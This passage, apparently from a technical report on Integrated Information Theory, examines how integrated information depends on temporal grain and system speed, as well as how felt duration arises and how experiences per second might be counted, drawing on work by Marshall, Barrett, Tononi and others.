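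The trends persisted under anaesthesia, so Leung and Tsuchiya suspected that the way the matrices were estimated had produced them. They tried to cancel the trends out by dividing waking Φ by anaesthetised Φ. With skipping, this ratio peaked at an intermediate timescale, between 8 and 16 milliseconds by eye and at about 5 milliseconds on a fitted curve. The peak was shallow, with the logarithm of the ratio on the fitted curve rising from 0.433 at one millisecond to only about 0.487 at the top. With downsampling, the ratio was highest at the shortest timescales and had no intermediate peak.

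Taking the ratio is a reasonable way to remove an artefact, but the ratio peaks at the timescale where anaesthesia reduces Φ by the largest proportion. IIT gives that timescale no special status, because the theory selects the grain at which the conscious system's integrated information is itself highest.

Leung and Tsuchiya consider two explanations for the missing peak in Φ. One is that longer timescales leave fewer transitions to count, which can make a system look more deterministic than it is and so inflate Φ. This could explain the rise with downsampling but not the fall with skipping. The other is that a brain has no single delay. To test the second, they let the delays in the simulation vary between 9 and 11 steps. Φ still peaked at about 10, but with skipping its maximum dropped from about 0.13 to 0.025. Adding a third channel that was left out of the analysis shrank the peak further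 without moving it much. In a real brain, where many different delays overlap and most cells go unrecorded, the peak could disappear.

The 5-millisecond value lies between the few milliseconds a signal takes to travel from one neuron to another and the 18 milliseconds of a flicker cycle. Leung and Tsuchiya suggest that skipping detects delays between neurons, whereas downsampling detects the duration of states that affect other neurons. If so, the 5-millisecond peak may reflect how fast signals travel in a fly's brain and have little to do with how long the fly's experiences last.

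The simulations show that Φ can recover a known delay, even from noisy and incomplete data. The recordings don't identify the grain of a fly's experience, if flies have experiences at all. A pair of channels is very unlikely to be a complex, and the channels are much coarser than neurons. The matrices also came from observing the brain's activity, whereas IIT defines them by what would happen if an experimenter put the system into each of its states.

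Barrett and colleagues object more generally to calling any value computed from brain data an approximation of Φ. In their view, the brain's Φ has no definite value to approximate, so every measure that researchers have applied to brain data is only a proxy. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's because both give a definite path for a rocket and physicists can put a limit on the difference. Gross domestic product, by contrast, is a proxy for a country's standard of living because no formula connects the two.

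### When the next state depends on the past

The argument for that last claim comes from *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (Barrett and Mediano, 2019). The probabilities in IIT's formulas have definite values only if the system's present state includes everything relevant to what happens next. Such a system is called Markovian, or memoryless.

Their example of a system that isn't memoryless starts with a number that goes up or down by one at each step, with equal probability. The system is on when the number is above some threshold, and we record only whether it is on. How likely is the system to stay on?

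- If it was off one step ago, the number is now exactly one above the threshold, so there is a one-in-two chance that the system will go off.
- If it was off two steps ago but on one step ago, the number is now exactly two above the threshold, and the system can't go off at the next step.

The present state is "on" in both cases, so there is no single probability to write in the matrix. We could average over all the values the number might have, but we would have to choose their weights. IIT weights every possibility equally, since any other choice would depend on what an observer knows. Equal weights are impossible here because the number can be any whole number above the threshold, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one.

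Barrett and Mediano cite evidence of memory in brain dynamics at many levels, from electrical recordings at the scalp to currents through channels in a cell's membrane. Leung and Tsuchiya mention recordings from monkey cortex, which researchers have modelled using the previous 10 or 20 time steps of 5 milliseconds each. In these models, 50 to 100 milliseconds of history help to predict the next value, which is longer than the suggested human update grain.

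Barrett and Mediano argue that IIT's search across grains yields no result if even one grain has memory. Restricting the search to memoryless grains could avoid this problem, but it might exclude most of the levels at which neuroscientists describe the brain, possibly including minicolumns.

Barrett and Mediano consider another repair, which treats every possible past history as equally likely and makes the history ever longer. For some systems the probabilities would settle, but not for the wandering number, because its possible range keeps growing. Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull suggested in 2021 that IIT could use whole future trajectories as well as the next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that this doesn't solve the problem. Testing integration requires working out how one part of a system would develop without any information about another part's present state, and assigning probabilities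 to that present state still leaves the other part's history unspecified.

Barrett and Mediano raised two further problems. The first was that IIT 3.0 needed a measure of distance between states, and they saw no principled way to choose one. Version 4.0 doesn't use such a distance. The second problem, which still applies, concerns quantities that vary continuously without precise limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. IIT starts by treating all states as equally likely, which is impossible for such a quantity. Dividing the voltage into a finite number of levels would help only if there were a principled way to choose the levels and integrated information didn't grow without limit as the levels became finer.

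### How far IIT can answer

Marshall and colleagues do not cite the objection about memory, but their framework contains a partial answer to it. The macro unit α, made of two noisy AND gates, has memory. When α is off, its probability of turning on is 0.0025 if both gates are off and 0.003 if one of them is on. Its history helps distinguish these cases, because when α has just turned off, one gate is nearly always still on.

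The framework still gives α a single probability of coming on, 0.0028, because it weights the three "off" combinations equally, as if an experimenter had set the gates, and ignores how α came to be off. The same method works for any macro unit whose micro units are finite in number and memoryless. Memory at a coarse grain is therefore not enough to make φ_s undefined. (Barrett and colleagues cite a 2024 version of the framework but do not discuss this step.)

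A drawback of this answer is that an α left to run by itself for a long time comes on with a probability closer to 0.0025 than to 0.0028, because both gates are usually off. A proponent of IIT can accept this, since the theory is about what a system would do under intervention, not what it usually does. Someone who wants φ_s to describe the brain as it actually operates will find the answer less satisfying.

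The answer also relies on there being a finest level that is finite and memoryless. Marshall and colleagues assume such a level, with micro units that have two states each and a complete model of those units. If the finest level of nature is continuous, as it is in most of fundamental physics, there may be no such model, and the objection applies again in full at that level.

Even if a suitable finest level exists, nobody could know a brain's full transition probability matrix at that level. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their principles can at most be a heuristic guide to likely complexes and units. They also treat the matrix as constant, which they describe as a convenience, since under IIT it should change with every update. This matters more for longer grains, because calculating the φ_s of a unit defined over many micro updates means applying the same matrix repeatedly,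 when the real one would change with each update.

Others set the problem aside in practice. *Dynamic Computation in Visual Thalamocortical Networks* accepts that brain dynamics have memory but maintains that researchers can still apply the definition of Φ to data. Leung and Tsuchiya's simulation with variable delays partly supports this. They were able to use Φ to find the right timescale in a system with memory because they averaged over the histories in their data. Φ is therefore useful for finding delays, but the average depends on the data, and IIT needs a value that is intrinsic to the system.

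Tononi and Koch (2016) responded to an earlier version of the criticism in *A reply to Barrett (2016)*, three years before Barrett and Mediano published the argument about memory. Adam Barrett had argued in a commentary that IIT doesn't fit the continuous fields of modern physics. According to *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality*, Tononi and Koch conceded that Φ would tend to infinity for a continuous field without a specified level of detail, but held that spacetime may not be continuous at the fundamental level. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* objects that any such graininess would be at around 10⁻⁴³ seconds, and that it is hard to see what this has to do with experience. IIT does allow for a very large gap between the finest grain and the conscious one. But if a micro update were that short, a 30-millisecond unit would have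 an update grain τ of about 10⁴¹, and no search could cover the possible mappings.

### Replacing grains with fields

Barrett proposes rebuilding IIT on continuous fields, because physicists use such fields to describe nature at the most basic observable level. He singles out the electromagnetic field because it can take on complex configurations in a brain. On this view, the field is conscious, and neurons are still essential because they shape it. A formula for the information intrinsic to a field's configuration at an instant would not refer to past or future states, so memory would no longer be a problem. It would also remove the need to compare different ways of dividing the brain into units. Nobody has yet found such a formula, and Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether IIT can be repaired.

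Barrett and Mediano also mention a more conservative option that would keep discrete grains and draw on Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. This entropy measures how unpredictable a system is, and mathematicians define it as the upper limit over all possible grainings. For a system that runs in continuous time, it is a rate, so it doubles if everything happens twice as fast. Unlike φ_s, a measure of consciousness built on this entropy could therefore depend directly on speed.

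The field version's formula would use only the configuration at an instant, so it would have no update grain τ. IIT would then lose its present explanation of why a moment of human experience lasts tens or hundreds of milliseconds rather than microseconds or minutes.

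## What a change of speed does to integrated information

IIT's own measures do not depend on how fast a system runs, unlike a measure built on Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. If every part of a system speeds up by the same factor and all transition probabilities per update stay the same, the system's borders, update grain τ, φ_s and Φ do not change, and only the number of seconds per update does.

Marshall and colleagues do not state this result. It is a deduction from the published definitions, and it has four premises:

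1. The transition probability matrix is the whole physical description of a system. Tononi and Boly equate a substrate's causal power with this matrix, and leave no further role for properties such as mass and charge.
2. φ_s depends only on the system's current state and on two matrices derived from the full one, for causes and for effects. Φ depends on the same things.
3. Each candidate in the search for the grain consists of micro units, a whole number of micro updates, a mapping and a share of the background. No candidate has a length in seconds.
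4. A uniform speed-up changes neither the full matrix nor the sequence of states.

The speed-up therefore leaves every candidate's φ_s unchanged, and the same candidate still has the highest value. If a micro update lasted δ seconds before the speed-up, the winning grain lasted τδ seconds, and at k times the speed it lasts τδ/k seconds. At a thousand times the speed, the macro update of the eight-unit circuit would shrink from, say, two milliseconds to two microseconds, and the circuit's φ_s would stay at 1.118.

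The cause–effect structure also stays the same, and IIT identifies that structure with what the experience is like. So a state of the fast system and the matching state of the slow one would feel the same. These formulas don't determine how many such experiences fit into a second.

The argument still holds for a system that learns, although learning changes the matrix. In Tononi and Boly's account, the probabilities change at every update according to which states actually occur, so a faster system that goes through the same states would go through the same series of matrices.

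The best way to resist the conclusion is to attack the first premise. Barrett and colleagues discuss the proposal that the electromagnetic field is what is conscious. On that proposal, a faster brain would differ physically from the original in more than speed, because the same charges moving a thousand times faster make currents, and hence magnetic fields, a thousand times stronger. Nobody has yet found the formula that would determine whether this alters the experience.

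### The same result in continuous time

Neurons don't wait for a common tick before they change state. A more natural model gives each possible change a rate, the average number of times per second that it would happen. These rates form a matrix Q, and the transition probability matrix over an interval of d seconds is

T(d) = exp(Qd).

The exponential of a matrix chains together a very large number of very short steps. Multiplying every rate in Q by k changes T(d) = exp(Qd) to exp(kQd), which is T(kd). The fast system therefore does in d seconds exactly what the slow one does in kd seconds. If φ_s is highest for the slow system at an interval d*, it is highest for the fast one at d*/k, and its maximum value is the same.

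Take two units, A and B. While they disagree, each switches at a rate of 95 times per second. While they agree, each switches at a rate of 5 times per second. The matrix Q, in switches per second, is then:

| From | To both off | To only A on | To only B on | To both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | −10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only A on | 95 | −190 | 0 | 95 |
| Only B on | 95 | 0 | −190 | 95 |
| Both on | 0 | 5 | 5 | −10 |

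(The negative entries are the total rates of leaving each state.)

T(d) can't go directly into IIT's formulas, because IIT requires units to be conditionally independent, meaning that, given the present state, the next state of one unit carries no information about the next state of the other. This fails over an interval because if A switches early, it may make B switch too before the interval ends. If both units start on, T(d) gives a probability of 0.844 that both are on after 30.5 milliseconds. Each unit separately has a probability of 0.8686 of being on, so independence would give only 0.8686², or 0.754. The usual remedy, which Marshall and colleagues also apply to macro units, is to calculate each unit's probabilities separately and multiply them.

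With both units on, each is still on after d seconds with probability P = ½(1 + a + b). Here a measures how much a unit's next state depends on its own present state, and b how much it depends on the other unit's:

a = e^(−100d) cosh(90d), b = e^(−100d) sinh(90d).

Cutting a connection replaces the other unit's state with a coin flip, which removes b. The cause side gives the lower value here, so the revised φ_s is the smaller of

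2P²/(1 + 2ab) × log₂[(1 + a + b)/(1 + a)] and −log₂(P²).

The second expression is the cap that Mayner and colleagues introduced.

| Interval, original system | Interval, 1,000 times faster | φ_s of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 10 µs | 0.141 |
| 20 ms | 20 µs | 0.274 |
| 30.5 ms | 30.5 µs | 0.406 |
| 60 ms | 60 µs | 0.293 |
| 100 ms | 100 µs | 0.183 |

The peak moves from about 30 milliseconds to about 30 microseconds, but its height stays at 0.406. Neither unit alone exceeds 0.27 at any interval, so the pair has the highest value of these candidates at both speeds.

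φ_s is low at short intervals because the units have hardly had time to change, and low at long ones because they have forgotten where they started. Short intervals also leave little time for the parts to affect each other. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) reports this effect for a proxy measure called Φᴿ. Over short lags the system was very predictable, but mostly from its parts taken separately, so Φᴿ was low. Over longer lags the system became less predictable and Φᴿ rose.

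The example is simpler than a full search. The procedure in *Intrinsic units* also removes some influences that pass through other units during a long update. That step requires a smallest update, which a continuous process doesn't have. So these numbers show how the peak moves with speed, but not which grain that procedure would select.

There is also more than one way to cut a connection over an interval. *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory* distinguishes injecting noise once at the start, as the calculation above does, from injecting it throughout. An earlier paper, *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018), injects fresh noise at every update. The choice can change the value of φ_s, but it doesn't change the effect of speed. To inject noise throughout, one averages the rates in Q over the states of the missing input, and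 if all the rates are k times higher, so are their averages. The result would fail only if the noise kept changing at the same rate per second when the system's speed changed.

### Whether there is a peak at all

Under the 2023 definition, the same two units have no best grain. The pair's φ_s peaks at about 0.445, at 17 milliseconds. But a single unit almost certainly keeps its state over a very short interval, and φ_s under this definition keeps increasing with reliability. The φ_s of each unit alone therefore approaches 1 as the interval shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so some shorter interval always gives a higher value.

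Tononi and Boly avoid this by assuming that there are finitely many units and that these have a finest grain and update in discrete steps. They acknowledge that IIT needs both assumptions to define its minima and maxima. The revised definition removes this problem, since a unit that is certain to stay in its current state has no surprise value, but it doesn't guarantee a peak in every continuous system.

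A peak also has to be unique. *System, Subsystem, Hive* points out that IIT can explain why experience has a typical grain only if very different grains never tie for the highest value. A change of speed can't break such a tie. If 30 and 300 milliseconds tied in the slow system, 30 and 300 microseconds would tie in the fast one.

Some descriptions of IIT choose the grain differently. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), the unit of subjective time is the one that maximises the rate of information integration, whereas Marshall and colleagues maximise φ_s itself. In the two-unit example, the pair has 13.3 ibits per second at its 30.5-millisecond grain and 14.1 at 10 milliseconds, and the figure approaches 14.4 as the interval shrinks to zero. A rule based on rates would therefore find no best interval. Where such a rule did find one, a uniform speed-up would still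 leave τ unchanged, because multiplying every rate by the same number doesn't change which is highest. The highest rate would rise by a factor of k, however, so on that version of the theory the measure would depend on speed.

In *Informational structures*, Esteban, Galadí and colleagues (2018) instead define integrated information for continuous space and time. They start from a system's global attractor, roughly the set of states and paths towards which everything eventually settles. If the laws of motion don't change with time, running them k times faster moves the system along the same paths sooner. The attractor stays the same, so a structure derived from its shape would too, and nobody has to choose a time interval first.

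### Updates instead of seconds

The older exclusion axiom seems to conflict with this result. As Scholarpedia's *Integrated information theory* states it, an experience "flows at the speed it flows, neither faster nor slower", which one could read as a definite speed in seconds.

The current theory counts updates and does not require spacetime to be fundamental, so it has no obvious place for such a speed. Marshall and colleagues also hold that the matrix is the physical universe, not just a description of it. Two universes with the same matrix in the same state would then be one universe, so speeding up everything at once, clocks included, would change nothing. Few people will object, since nobody inside the universe could detect a difference.

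Speeding up one mind but not the rest of the world is a real change, because a wall clock then ticks fewer times per update of that mind. For IIT, this changes how the mind relates to its surroundings, whereas φ_s measures only the effects of the mind's substrate on itself. The mind could still notice that the clock looks slow, because the slow clock would put its units into different states. But then the states would differ as well as the speed, and Φ might differ with them.

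When Tononi and Boly suggest that a macro state in the human brain might last 30 milliseconds, they accordingly call this "clock time".

A universe that contains both a fast system and a slow one remains difficult to describe in IIT. The theory uses one matrix for the whole universe, and that matrix covers one update of all the units. Both systems therefore share the same micro updates, so the fast system can't simply have shorter ones.

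### If physics fixes the micro update

If there is a smallest step of change, the same for everything, then a system that runs ten times slower than another goes through ten times as many micro updates in each of its steps. The two systems then have different matrices at the micro grain, so the fourth premise no longer holds.

The slow and fast systems can still match at a coarser grain. If ten micro updates of the slow system yield the same cause and effect matrices as one micro update of the fast system, φ_s is the same at those two grains, because the calculation uses no further detail about the micro updates. But the slow system also has candidates with no counterpart in the fast one, and one of those may have the highest φ_s.

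For example, the single unit keeps its state with probability 0.95 per micro update. A copy that runs ten times slower keeps its state with probability 0.9948 per micro update, so it has a 0.95 probability of being in the same state after ten updates.

| Unit | Best τ, 2023 definition | φ_s | Best τ, revised definition | φ_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0.880 | 7 | 0.417 |
| Ten times slower | 1 | 0.987 | 68 | 0.426 |

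The invariance nearly holds under the revised definition. The best grain is about ten times as long in the slow unit, and φ_s is almost the same. The small difference arises because the grains available to the slow unit are more finely spaced, so one of them falls closer to the optimum. The invariance does not hold under the 2023 definition, where φ_s is highest for both units at a grain of a single micro update. Slowing the unit down therefore raises φ_s without lengthening the grain.

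A change of speed can also change the borders of a complex. In the two-unit system above, a short enough micro update would make each unit's φ_s higher than the pair's under the 2023 definition, so the pair would no longer be a complex.

How far this undermines the result depends on where the peak lies. If a conscious grain spans an enormous number of micro updates, a system running a thousand times faster still has many per step. The continuous model then describes both systems well, and the peak moves as it predicts. A 30-millisecond grain would meet this condition if micro updates were anywhere near the smallest times in physics. If the peak lies at or near the micro grain, the continuous model may not hold, and the peak may not move as predicted.

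### If only some parts speed up

If unit A runs 1,000 times faster and B is unchanged, A's earlier state stops influencing it within roughly ten microseconds, and from then on A mostly follows B. B takes milliseconds to respond to anything, so A's state is gone before B can react to it. The cut from A to B therefore makes almost no difference, and the pair's revised φ_s drops from 0.406 to less than 0.001. B alone reaches about 0.43, at an interval of 38 milliseconds, so the complex shrinks from the pair to B.

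Units with different update lengths can still belong to one complex. This pair splits because the fast unit loses its information before the slow one can use it. A fast unit that held its state for long enough could remain part of the complex.

The same problem arises, more mildly, when a whole system speeds up but its environment stays slow. Calculating the complex's causes involves the background's past state, which is easier to estimate if the background has barely changed than if it changes at every step. Over longer updates, a slow background may also relay influence between macro units too late. φ_s could therefore change even though every connection inside the system has sped up equally. The result is exact only if the background speeds up too or makes no difference.

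This is also why comparisons between species are poor tests of the result. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* contrasts the human flicker threshold of about 60 hertz with 180 hertz for the green bottle fly *Lucilia sericata*. Even if the fly's whole brain were three times as fast as a human's, it would still have different units and connections, and so a different matrix.

### If signals between distant parts take as long as before

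A signal that travels at ten metres per second covers 30 centimetres in 30 milliseconds, but only 0.3 millimetres in 30 microseconds. If someone sped up the processing in a brain a thousandfold without making its signals travel faster, a signal could not reach most of the brain within one of the new, shorter updates.

In Leung and Tsuchiya's simulations of a two-channel system with a built-in delay of ten steps, Φ peaked at ten steps. If the steps became a thousand times shorter but the delay still lasted as many seconds, it would span ten thousand steps, and the two channels could be integrated only over an update about that long. So τ might go up by a factor of a thousand while the grain stayed the same in seconds.

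But local noise builds up over so many steps. If it erases all trace of a region's state within fifty steps, that state can have no effect after ten thousand. The regions might then have a higher φ_s separately, each with a short grain, than together with a long one. In that case, the complex would split into several, each probably with far less Φ than the original, because the number of possible distinctions and relations grows steeply with the number of units.

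The layout of the connections could prevent this. A complex needs every possible cut to sever something that matters, but its units don't all have to reach one another within one update. Tononi and Boly argue that a dense lattice, in which each unit connects to its neighbours, holds together well for this reason, and that the back of the human cortex resembles one. They put most connections between pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, within 200 to 300 micrometres, which is about the 0.3 millimetres that the signal can still cover. Such a lattice might just stay in one piece, though its Φ would change without its long-range connections. A network of modules joined by a few long fibres would be much more likely to split along its weak points, which Tononi and Boly call "fault lines".

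### If speed brings noise

Fast components often make more mistakes. In the two-unit copying network from the start of the report, where each unit copies the other correctly with probability p, the 2023 definition gives

φ_s = 2p² × log₂(2p).

If a speed-up reduces p from 0.75 to 0.65, φ_s falls from 0.658 to 0.320. Under that definition, extra noise always lowers φ_s in this network.

The revised definition can reverse the effect. At p = 0.95, the cap limits φ_s to 0.148 because the network is so predictable. A speed-up that lowered p to 0.75 would raise φ_s to 0.658, whereas under the 2023 definition it would lower φ_s from 1.671 to 0.658. Whether a fast, error-prone processor has more or less integrated information than a slow, reliable one can therefore depend on the version of the theory.

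Noise can also shift the grain. A unit that keeps its state with probability 0.95 has its highest revised φ_s at seven updates. At a probability of 0.90, the peak comes at three updates and falls from 0.417 to 0.404. The shift could be much greater in larger systems. *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* studies a kinetic Ising model, in which each unit tends to align with the others to a degree that depends on the noise. As the system approaches the critical point between order and disorder, its response time grows without limit. A small change in noise near that point could therefore alter the best grain far more than the speed-up did.

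Noise in the recording, as distinct from noise in the system, could easily be mistaken for an effect of speed. The proxy Φᴿ is multiplied by about exp(−p/0.04), where p is now the level of measurement noise, so a level of 0.04 leaves 37% of the original value and a level of 0.1 leaves 8%. If a faster system is harder to record cleanly, its measured integration could fall sharply even though its causal organisation had not changed.

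## Felt duration and the number of experiences in a second

Someone who hears the fourth note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is still aware of the three notes before it. Those notes have stopped sounding, but they seem to have happened just now, as part of the same experience. An experience can therefore feel as though it lasts for some time. If it feels that long because it takes that long, speeding up a brain would make each of its experiences feel shorter.

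IIT's proponents think felt duration has a different source. In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) argue that a single brain state can specify a whole felt stretch of time, including its order and direction.

### How one state can feel extended

The present, as a person feels it, runs from a "now", where the newest note appears, back to a "then", where the oldest note fades out. Comolatti and colleagues call the parts of this present "moments". "Stretches" is a less confusing word, since a moment can also mean one whole experience. A stretch may be a note, a pause, or several notes with the pauses between them. Four properties hold for every stretch except the whole present and the single instants, which are the shortest stretches a person can make out:

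- Directedness: a stretch points away from itself, from the now towards the then.
- Inclusion: it lies within longer stretches and contains shorter ones, some nearer the now and some nearer the then.
- Connection: it partly overlaps an earlier stretch and a later one (only one of these at either edge of the present), and each overlap is also a stretch.
- Fusion: two overlapping stretches together make up a longer one, so the present has no gaps.

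If IIT is right, something in the brain must have a cause–effect structure with the same four properties. The proposed candidate is a chain of units in which influence runs mostly one way. The model has seven units within a larger complex, running from *a* at the "then" end to *g* at the "now" end. Each unit has a strong connection to its neighbour on the "then" side, a weak connection to its neighbour on the "now" side, and a medium-strength connection to itself.

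Because of this lopsided wiring, the causes of a run of units lie nearer the "now" end and its effects nearer the "then" end. Three runs are enough to show the pattern:

| Run of units | Its cause | Its effect |
|---|---|---|
| *b* to *f* | *c* to *f* | *b* to *e* |
| *c* to *f* | *d* to *f* | *c* to *e* |
| *b* to *e* | *c* to *e* | *b* to *d* |

The longest run is *b* to *f*. Its cause contains both the cause and the effect of *c* to *f*, and its effect contains both the cause and the effect of *b* to *e*. The longest run therefore contains one shorter run towards the now and another towards the then. These two runs overlap in *c* to *e*, which is also a distinction, and together they cover the longest run. In a grid with equally strong connections in both directions, causes and effects coincide. IIT's proponents use such grids to explain why space feels extended but doesn't seem to flow.

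Barrett and colleagues, who are critical of much else in IIT, count this as a notable achievement that no other major theory of consciousness has matched. They explain the result by noting that splitting an unbroken run of units always cuts a connection, whereas a set with a gap can be split at the gap without cutting any. That can't fully explain the seven-unit model. Only 28 of its 127 possible sets of units are unbroken runs, but 79 sets specify distinctions, so at least 51 of those 79 must have gaps. Comolatti and colleagues concentrate on the unbroken runs. Since IIT identifies an experience with the whole cause–effect structure, the other distinctions ought to affect how time feels too, but it isn't clear how.

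The chain is also a conjecture. Nobody knows which parts of the brain support the feeling of flow, though areas that process speech and music are natural candidates.

### Felt time and clock time

In the model, the notes reach the chain through a delay line, a second row of units outside the complex. A sound enters at the "now" end of the delay line and moves along it one unit at a time. Each unit of the chain takes on the state of the delay-line unit beside it. If a macro state covers 30 milliseconds, seven units hold a trace of about 210 milliseconds of sound. When units *d* and *g* are on and the rest are off, the listener hears one note now and feels that another came shortly before it.

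Comolatti and colleagues define the duration of a stretch as the number of instants it contains, so the present in this example is seven instants long. The 210 milliseconds describe the sounds that put the chain into its state, and the feeling doesn't depend on them. If an experimenter switched on *d* and *g* directly, without any sound, the listener should feel the same two notes in the same order.

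Neuroscientists could test this if they found such a chain. Stimulating a unit near the "now" end should produce a sensation that seems to be happening now, and stimulating one near the "then" end should produce a sensation that seems to have happened a little earlier.

The account also allows the brain to revise its experience of the recent past. Signals from higher areas could change the units near the "then" end after a stimulus has gone. This might explain why a later line can cancel the offset of an earlier one in the experiments Herzog and colleagues describe.

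A longer chain should give a longer present. Estimates of how long the present lasts range from about 300 milliseconds to three seconds, and William James thought it might reach 12 seconds. At 30 milliseconds per unit, these durations would require chains of 10, 100 and 400 units. The 210 milliseconds is only a convenient assumption, and Tononi and Boly allow for a present of a second or more.

Now suppose the chain, the delay line and the rest of the brain all go through the same states a thousand times faster. A uniform speed-up leaves the cause–effect structure of each state unchanged, so each present still contains seven instants in the same order. It feels just as long, although the trace it holds now covers only 0.21 milliseconds of clock time.

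A fast brain with equally fast ears would not go through the same states if it listened to an ordinary orchestra. A 30-millisecond note would last for about 143 consecutive presents. The brain might not even hear a note, because orchestras tune to an A that vibrates 440 times a second, and one present would cover less than a tenth of a vibration. Each present could still feel as long as a human one, but much less would happen in it.

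Felt duration in this sense is different from how fast time seems to pass. Comolatti and colleagues leave this apparent speed out of their main account, suggesting only that strong emotions, deep meditation and drugs may slow or quicken it by changing the strength of connections in the chain. If so, time could seem to slow down for someone whose brain was running at normal speed. A uniform speed-up of the brain would not have this effect, because it doesn't change how strongly the units influence one another at each update.

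Adding up the felt lengths of successive presents doesn't measure how much felt time there is in a second either. In the seven-unit model, a short note stays in the present for 210 milliseconds while it moves from the now to the then. The note would be part of seven experiences if a new one began every 30 milliseconds, and about 210 if a new one began every millisecond. The sum would count the note once for each experience, so the size of the error would depend on how many experiences there are.

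### What joins one experience to the next

Northoff and Zilio object that IIT explains integration within an experience but not between experiences. They distinguish three tasks for the brain. It combines its inputs into one content, such as a word. It relates that content to others, such as the rest of the sentence, over roughly 300 milliseconds to three seconds. It also fits all of this into a much longer stream of consciousness. In their view, IIT deals only with the first task and attributes the apparent continuity of experience to the similarity between successive brain states.

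The chain model, published after their paper, addresses part of the complaint. If a present can last a second or more, one experience can contain a short phrase with its words in order.

This answer also has to account for rhythm. When bursts of noise separate three drumbeats, a listener hears the beats as a rhythm and the noise as an interruption. If one experience contained only a beat and the next only noise, the experiences would occur in succession, but the listener wouldn't experience one sound as following another. At 120 beats a minute, the three beats span one second. The seven-unit chain can't hold even two of them, but a chain of about 34 units could hold all three. For slower rhythms, Comolatti and colleagues could appeal to higher areas of the brain, which respond to longer stretches of sound, or to signals from those areas that keep earlier sounds in the present.

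However long the chain is, each present is followed by another, and nothing in the model binds the two together. In IIT, relations hold within a single cause–effect structure, so none connects a structure to its successor. Even the movement of a note from one unit to the next happens in the delay line, which is outside the complex.

IIT's proponents don't regard this as a gap. Comolatti and colleagues find it unclear what it would mean for parts of an experience to overlap across clock time. They also deny that flow is essential to consciousness, since people report experiences with no sense of time in deep meditation and on psychedelic drugs. That is a good reason not to make time an axiom, but it doesn't explain why this evening's experiences belong to one stream. Similarity alone can't be the reason, because two people with identical brains in identical states would have identical experiences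 and still be two people. A proponent could add that successive experiences in one stream share a substrate, which seems right, though incomplete.

The number of experiences in a second depends on a rule that must come from elsewhere, because there is no physical link between experiences whose breaks could help us count them.

### Windows that don't overlap

If a brain's micro updates each last one millisecond and every intrinsic unit has an update grain τ of 30, one way to count experiences is to divide the second into consecutive 30-millisecond windows, with one experience in each. This gives about 33 experiences a second.

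Tononi and Koch tentatively suggested something like this in a 2015 footnote. They reasoned that if two successive experiences used the same mechanisms over overlapping windows, those mechanisms would exert their causal power twice. The stream of consciousness would then be a series of snapshots, though each snapshot could contain motion. Barrett and colleagues also interpret the exclusion axiom this way. They describe each experience as occupying a region of space and a window of time, and all experiences together as filling space and time without overlaps or gaps.

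IIT doesn't determine where the first window starts. Suppose that a unit counts as on if a certain neuron fires at least once in the window, and that the neuron fires at 118 and 121 milliseconds. If one window starts at 90 milliseconds and the next at 120, each contains a spike, and the unit is on twice in a row. If the windows start ten milliseconds later, at 100 and 130, the first contains both spikes, so the unit is on only once and the experiences are different.

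A proponent might use the principle of maximal existence to select the windows with the highest φ_s. But φ_s varies with the state of the system, so these windows might be unevenly spaced and leave gaps. Experiences are also harder to count when units have different update grains. If some units of a complex have a τ of 20 and others a τ of 30, their windows end together only once every 60 milliseconds. There could then be 50, 33 or 17 experiences a second, depending on which windows one counts.

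### A window that slides

Marshall and colleagues don't have to choose where a window starts, because they read each macro state backwards from the present micro update, "in a 'sliding window' fashion". In the example with two spikes, the unit turns on at 118 milliseconds and stays on for 33 micro updates in a row, until the later spike drops out of the window.

If there is a new experience for each newly defined macro state, a second contains 1,000 experiences. Comolatti and colleagues come close to saying this. They write that the system in principle specifies a new cause–effect structure at every micro update, although structures close together in time will be identical or nearly so, "and so will the corresponding experiences".

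This is hard to reconcile with the concern about doing causal work twice, since neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 milliseconds. But the current definition of a complex doesn't rule out this overlap, because it compares only candidates in the present state of the universe, not a system with itself a millisecond later. Anyone who shares the concern would have to add a rule about time.

Comolatti and colleagues write that a new experience arises at every tick of the clock and exists over a short interval, for which they suggest 30 milliseconds. Taken literally, with ticks of one millisecond, this would mean that 30 experiences exist at once in the same piece of brain, which exclusion is supposed to forbid. The count of 1,000 experiences per second makes sense only if each experience exists at a single micro update and the preceding 29 updates only help define its state.

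The bigger problem with this rule is that the count depends on how long a micro update lasts, which nobody knows. Comolatti and colleagues assume, for illustration, that each micro update lasts about a picosecond. A person would then have about a trillion experiences a second, nearly all of them exactly like the one before. No psychological experiment could distinguish that person from someone who had a thousand a second.

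### Counting changes

Counting a new experience only when something changes may seem more sensible. Marshall and colleagues predict that, for a given set of causal powers, an experience changes only if at least one intrinsic unit switches its macro state. A neuron could fire somewhat earlier or more often without affecting the experience, as long as the unit it belongs to stayed on. In the example with two spikes, the unit changes twice, when it turns on and when it turns off.

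In the pair of copying units from the start of the report, each unit copies the other correctly three times in four. If the pair updates a thousand times a second, its state changes on an average of 687.5 of those updates. Counting changes therefore gives about 688 experiences a second, while both of the other rules give 1,000 because the pair's τ is one update.

Suppose a large complex has a million units and each switches twice a second. With micro updates of one millisecond, about 2,000 units switch at every update, so the complex changes practically every time and the count is again 1,000 a second. With micro updates of one picosecond, switches would rarely coincide, and the complex would change about two million times a second. Doubling the number of units would then double the number of experiences per second, even if none of the units ran any faster.

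According to Tononi and Boly, an experience depends on the connections within a complex as well as on its activity. They describe an experiment in which researchers repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together to briefly strengthen the connections between the corresponding parts of the cortex. Afterwards, two other spots that were farther apart looked closer together than before, even though they presumably triggered the same activity.

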